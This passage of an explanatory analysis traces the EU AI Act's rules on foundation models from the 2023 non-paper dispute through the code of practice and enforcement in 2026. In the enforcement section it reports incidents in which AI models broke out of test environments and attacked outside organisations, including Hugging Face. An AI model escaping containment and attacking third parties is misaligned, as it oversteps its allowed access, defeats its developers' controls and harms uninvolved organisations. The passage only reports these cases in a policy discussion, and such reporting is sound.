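The Future of Life Institute objected that developers already widely used model cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, and that a card contains the developer's assessment of its own model, with no outside assurance. It preferred the longer list of technical information in Parliament's text. But the developer would have supplied that information too, so the list addresses only the complaint about missing detail. Resolving the complaint about self-assessment would require outside testing, which Parliament also wanted.

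The wide use of model cards supported the three governments' opposition to "un-tested norms", but a legal duty would at least apply to developers that published nothing.

Stanford CRFM saw transparency as common ground between Parliament, Spain and the three governments, and on 1 December it proposed a longer compulsory report for commercial developers of all foundation models. It estimated the cost of each of the 16 items on top of what most developers already did. It rated the extra cost as "minimal" for 13 items, including computing power, benchmark results and intended uses, and as "some" for data sources, a summary of the data, and risks with their mitigations. The researchers left out legal fees and acknowledged that their estimates might be inaccurate and that disclosing data sources might need legal review because of potential liability. Even so, the estimates make it hard to defend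 a short model card on cost alone. They may also help explain why developers might resist disclosure about training data in particular.

### Whether the paper exempted foundation models "entirely"

France, Germany and Italy (2023) write that developers of foundation models "would have to" define model cards, and they allow for sanctions at a later stage. The Future of Life Institute's claim that the three governments proposed "exempting foundation models from regulation entirely" is therefore false if read literally. Further down the same page, the institute itself discusses adding model cards to the AI Act. Verfassungsblog describes a scheme with no external check and no sanctioning mechanism, which also leaves out the proposed governance body and the possible later sanctions.

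The letters that Marcus and Bengio signed call the codes voluntary, which is a possible but not the most natural reading of the text. AI4People complained, more accurately, that it was unclear who would monitor the codes, how, and with what accountability. The proposal would have placed no duty on developers that a regulator could enforce with a fine, at least for an initial period of unknown length. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, but an understandable one for someone who thinks that only enforceable duties count as regulation.

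### How many developers binding rules would reach

In the older of Marcus's two letters, the signatories estimate that the rules would cover "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each capitalised at more than $100 million, compared with thousands of potential deployers in the EU. They reason that few companies can afford to train a high-impact model. The passages Marcus reproduces do not list the companies.

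The figure applies only to the upper tier of a tiered approach. Parliament's June text had no tiers, so AI4People, which defended that text, could not use this argument. Open Future rejected uniform duties. It thought independent open-source developers could not meet Parliament's requirements, and in July it had joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in proposing lighter duties for them.

The estimate has some later support. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the computing threshold the negotiators had agreed, though that was a different threshold and the date was early. Bitkom objected to the criterion itself, because a model's size does not measure its risk. Bengio conceded in an email to Marcus that the criterion was imperfect, but thought any criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out.

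Cédric O also predicted, in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Innovator, that Parliament's rules would probably prevent European companies "from accessing models as effective as their foreign competitors". Regulating only a few companies would not remove this risk, because thousands of companies would be affected if a few American developers withheld their best models from Europe. The post offers no evidence that the developers would do so.

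The Le Monde signatories expected European developers to benefit, because compliance would act as a label of trust. But with an upper tier of 20 companies, the label would go mostly to American developers. Reuters had reported that the other side had the same worry about customers' trust.

### Safety, rights, copyright and competition

The critics agreed on binding rules but worried about different harms, which call for different rules. Marcus, Bengio, Hinton and the Future of Life Institute worried mainly about public safety. A special tier for the most powerful models suits this concern if those models carry the gravest risks.

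Amnesty International was concerned with fundamental rights. In its statement of 27 November, *EU* (2023), secretary general Agnès Callamard called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy and described discrimination in welfare, policing and border control. These examples mostly involve applications used by public authorities, and the three governments supported rules on applications. They therefore do little to counter the non-paper's approach to models. Her fear that Europe might lose the whole Act over the dispute was more relevant.

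Netzwerk Autorenrechte wanted developers to disclose information and bear responsibility for risks because, in its view, they had trained their models on works without their authors' knowledge or consent. A tier based on computing power would not solve this, since a small company can also train a model on unlicensed books. DIGITALEUROPE replied that EU copyright law already had relevant provisions, including an exception for text and data mining. Authors can opt out of that exception for commercial uses but cannot easily tell whether a developer has complied unless it discloses its training data.

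The SME alliance and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had reasons to care about fair competition. The alliance wanted to define "very large" models by computing power and numbers of end users and business users, following the EU's Digital Markets Act. That definition could exempt a dangerous model built by a start-up with few customers, the sort of gap the safety researchers wanted to close. It would also exempt many of the developers whose training data the authors wanted to see.

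### Breton's criticism of the lobbying

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, publicly criticised Mistral in late November. Open Future quotes him as saying that Big Tech and Mistral "do not represent the public interest". The fullest account of his remarks, HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), is a second-hand one on a software vendor's blog, so its details are less certain. According to HyScaler, Breton told start-ups and investors in Marseille that lobbying was common practice but that Mistral was protecting its own business. He praised Kyutai, a new French AI laboratory, as a venture for the public good. An anonymous lobbyist for another French company objected that Mistral's work was just as accessible to the public as Kyutai's.

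AI4People's covering statement cited Breton and went further, claiming that the three governments' position represented "non-European interests". It offered no evidence, and the companies with the best-documented access to the French and German governments were French and German. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, after Mistral's partnership with Microsoft became public, Green MEPs asked Breton and fellow commissioner Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Breton's criticism is a reason to check Mistral's claims carefully, but Mistral's commercial interest does not make those claims wrong.

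### The YouGov poll

The campaign group ControlAI, which wanted binding rules on foundation models, sponsored a YouGov poll while the letters were circulating. According to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), YouGov surveyed 4,393 adults online between 21 and 28 November: 1,095 in France, 1,136 in Germany, 1,110 in Spain and 1,052 in Italy. It weighted each sample to represent all adults in that country.

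In all four countries, more than 80% of respondents wanted the Act to hold the creators of AI models wholly or partly responsible for harm the models cause. No more than 6% in any country wanted only the distributors held responsible. More than two thirds wanted creators of foundation models to prove their models are safe, and in Spain 78% did. Trust in technology chief executives was low, at 19% in France, and was highest in Italy, at 28%.

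ControlAI's report paraphrased the questions instead of quoting them, so it is hard to judge how neutral they were. Small changes in wording can matter on a subject that most respondents had probably never considered. Davies's *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* presents the result on responsibility as support for making model creators legally liable "instead of" smaller companies. That misreads the figure, which includes people who wanted creators to be only partly responsible.

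The poll is reasonable evidence that few people in these countries wanted developers to bear no responsibility at all, but weaker evidence against the non-paper. A duty to prove safety went further than the documentation and testing that Spain proposed. ControlAI also published no results comparing support for binding rules with support for compulsory model cards, or showing what respondents would give up to have binding rules.

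## What the AI Act adopted and the evidence since

### How the deadlock ended

Parliament rejected the paper within days. Table.Media reported that a meeting of its shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow a law for their political groups, fell through on 20 November 2023. The Spanish presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep seeking an agreement. The Council's telecom working party was to try again on 23 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. The technical meeting with Parliament four days later still made no progress.

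The Commission had meanwhile circulated a compromise text, which Euractiv reported on 20 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept a separate class for models with systemic risk, and gave codes of practice a role in applying the duties. Parliament's negotiators moved in the same direction. Agence Europe reported that, at the meeting on 27 November, they suggested that a future AI Office could examine a developer's documentation and evaluate the model. They also proposed criteria that could be updated as the technology changed, and an exemption for models used in fundamental research. Versions of all these ideas are in the final Act.

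The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December with a political agreement that included two tiers of binding rules for models. President Macron criticised it three days later, saying that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out for several more weeks over trade secrets and the burden on developers, and Germany and Italy also took until the end of January to commit. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

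### Whether the three governments could have blocked the Act

Under the EU treaties, a qualified majority in the Council needs at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments that together represent more than 35% of the population can therefore block a majority, but only if there are at least four of them.

In 2023 Germany had about 84 million inhabitants, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, a total of 211 million out of the EU's roughly 449 million, or 47%. The other 24 states represented only 53%, well short of the 65% required. The Act would still have passed if all 24 had voted in favour, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. Any fourth state, even Malta with about 0.1% of the population, could have joined the three to block the Act. Abstaining would have been enough, because only votes in favour count towards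 the 65%.

On 21 November, Table.Media expected that rules for foundation models would not win a qualified majority. Blocking them required at least one more government to withhold support, which was reasonable to assume, but no fourth government had signed the paper. France, Germany and Italy probably had more influence than the voting rule alone gave them, because a presidency seldom wants to outvote the EU's three largest countries on an industrial question.

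### The paper and the final Act compared

The Act's rules on models are in Articles 51 to 56, and the fines are in Article 101.

| | The non-paper | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All foundation models | All general-purpose AI models, with fewer documentation duties for most open-source ones |
| Tiers | None | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | A published model card | Technical documentation for the authorities and downstream companies, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content |
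| Testing | Red-teaming, as an example of what a card could include | Evaluation and adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk only |
| Codes | The main source of the rules | A way to show compliance with duties set by law |
| Enforcement | A governance body with no stated power to order changes | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and order changes or a recall |
| Fines | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

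The Act covers a wide range of models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough to be covered. Many start-ups' models are that large. The upper tier, for models with systemic risk, is much narrower. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria such as the number of business users. That criterion is what remains of Spain's separate tier for widely used systems.

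The three governments wanted a public model card for every foundation model, which is more than the Act requires. Under the Act, providers give most of the documentation to downstream companies or, on request, to the authorities, and have to publish only a summary of the training content.

The company with the customer-service tool, which found no red-teaming results in its supplier's model card, would also get only partial help from the Act. It could complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the model rules, through its channel for downstream companies. The office could demand documents and eventually propose a fine. But if the model is below the upper tier, its developer has no legal duty to red-team it. The developer of a model in that tier must test it and document the tests for the AI Office. The Act entitles the downstream company to enough information to understand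 the model's capabilities and limitations, but does not clearly entitle it to see the test results.

The use of codes is the main part of the paper that survived in the Act. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets developers in the upper tier rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists. Following such a standard then creates a legal presumption that the developer complies, which is close to the paper's closing suggestion about technical standards. A developer that refuses the code still has the same duties and must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

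The Act also has something like the paper's observation period. Duties on new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike the paper, the Act fixed the dates in advance and did not require proof of repeated breaches before fines became available.

### The code of practice

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted the code, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, many of them from industry. It was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most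 advanced models.

Drafting the code reopened part of the 2023 dispute. In March 2025 Parliament's Brando Benifei and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for Spain, wrote with other MEPs to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Their letter, Benifei and Artigas (2025), *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, insisted that assessing and mitigating systemic risks was mandatory and asked her to reject any code that weakened that requirement. In July 2025 Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that nearly 50 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause on some of the Act's obligations, including those for general-purpose models. One of them was Arthur Mensch of Mistral, which signed the code anyway.

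The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list includes no Chinese developers. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The list therefore doesn't show that developers would have joined a code with no law behind it.

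### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed many of the duties on high-risk uses until December 2027. It did not change the date for enforcing the rules on models, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The outcome is nearly the reverse of what the three governments had asked for, which was binding rules on applications and a lenient start for models. The Commission can now fine a model's developer, while much of the law on high-risk applications does not yet apply.

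The Commission has started cautiously. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

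Companies had already reported more serious cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and sent more questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists some of them: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

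*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined any developer under these rules.

These incidents count against the paper's main premise, that the inherent risks lie in the application. The damage happened during the developers' own tests, before any customer had built a product. A defender of the paper could answer that agents, meaning models connected to tools and given tasks, caused the damage, and that an agent is already a kind of system. That is fair, but it is not obvious that rules for products on the market would have covered these agents either. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026),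 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether it covers these cases. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The Act's binding duties had applied for almost a year, though without penalties, and did not prevent the incidents.

Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups sent it a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes their argument that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed letters against the non-paper, also signed this one, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. CERNAI's notice is undated, but it describes a letter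 with the same addressees and demand. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official counted 34 in regulation and compliance and another 38 in AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more posts.

A second letter, which Uuk reported in November, objects that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, a criticism that opponents of model cards made in 2023. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to do this, but it is less clear whether it has enough staff.

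### Whether voluntary disclosure works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

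The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The range of scores is more informative. Since IBM can score 95, a developer that scores 14 is mostly choosing not to publish more. But the index measures how much developers publish, not whether the information is accurate or makes anyone safer.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, after critics had noticed that it was missing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its name for a longer safety report, and told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

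These cases are good evidence against leaving disclosure to developers, but weaker evidence against the non-paper, which would have made a card compulsory for each model. Releasing GPT-4.1 without one would have been a fairly clear breach. Publicity may have led Google and xAI to publish their cards, though both might have done so anyway. The cases do suggest that a developer under competitive pressure releases the model first and the card later. A scheme that relied on publicity would therefore have meant delays of some weeks, although the card is most useful before people start building on the model.

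### What happened to Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the largest language models in 2024. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that September that having a European language model was not enough as a business model, and the company turned to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI, including other developers' models. The Act had been in force for only a month, and its duties for model developers would not apply for another eleven months, so compliance costs cannot explain the decision. The coming rules may have put off investors, but Andrulis gave a commercial reason, and Aleph Alpha had called the final Act "not horrible".

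Mistral did much better. In February 2024, two months after the political agreement, Microsoft invested €15 million and began offering Mistral's models through its cloud service. Mistral raised about €600 million that June. In September 2025, a month after the duties began to apply, it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Its staff grew more than fiftyfold between the non-paper and May 2026.

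This is hard to reconcile with Cédric O's warning that the rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. But he was attacking Parliament's stricter text, and he could argue that Mistral did well because of the campaign against it. One company's growth also cannot show how fast it would have grown without the Act, or how many would-be founders never started companies.

The gap in capital is easier to see. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, more than twenty times Mistral's. OpenAI has to follow the same EU rules when it sells in Europe, so the rules alone can't explain much of that difference, even if they cost a small company relatively more. In The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 European leaders in science, technology and business complain that Europe competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital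 and computing power, but their first demand is simpler regulation. They evidently think both matter, but the letter argues for policy changes and doesn't measure the effect of either.

Mistral's example also weakens one argument for the tiers, which was that they would spare European developers the heavier duties. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If so, a European start-up crossed the threshold before the Act entered into force. O had predicted that small companies would cross it.

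### Whether the threshold was premature

The three governments objected to "un-tested norms", and the 10^25 threshold was one. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it believed were above the threshold, from 12 developers. The critics' estimate of fewer than 20 regulated companies still held, but the upper tier no longer covered only one or two exceptional models.

The threshold could also come to miss dangerous models. If developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability, they could eventually train a model as capable as today's best with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

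This is harder to fix because the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, older models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations no longer meet that definition, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow models to reach the same capabilities with less compute. A single threshold can't do both, which gives some support to Bitkom's complaint that size does not measure risk.

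But the legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51, in a copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the law. It can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. Both powers depend on the AI Office noticing such a model in time, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it.
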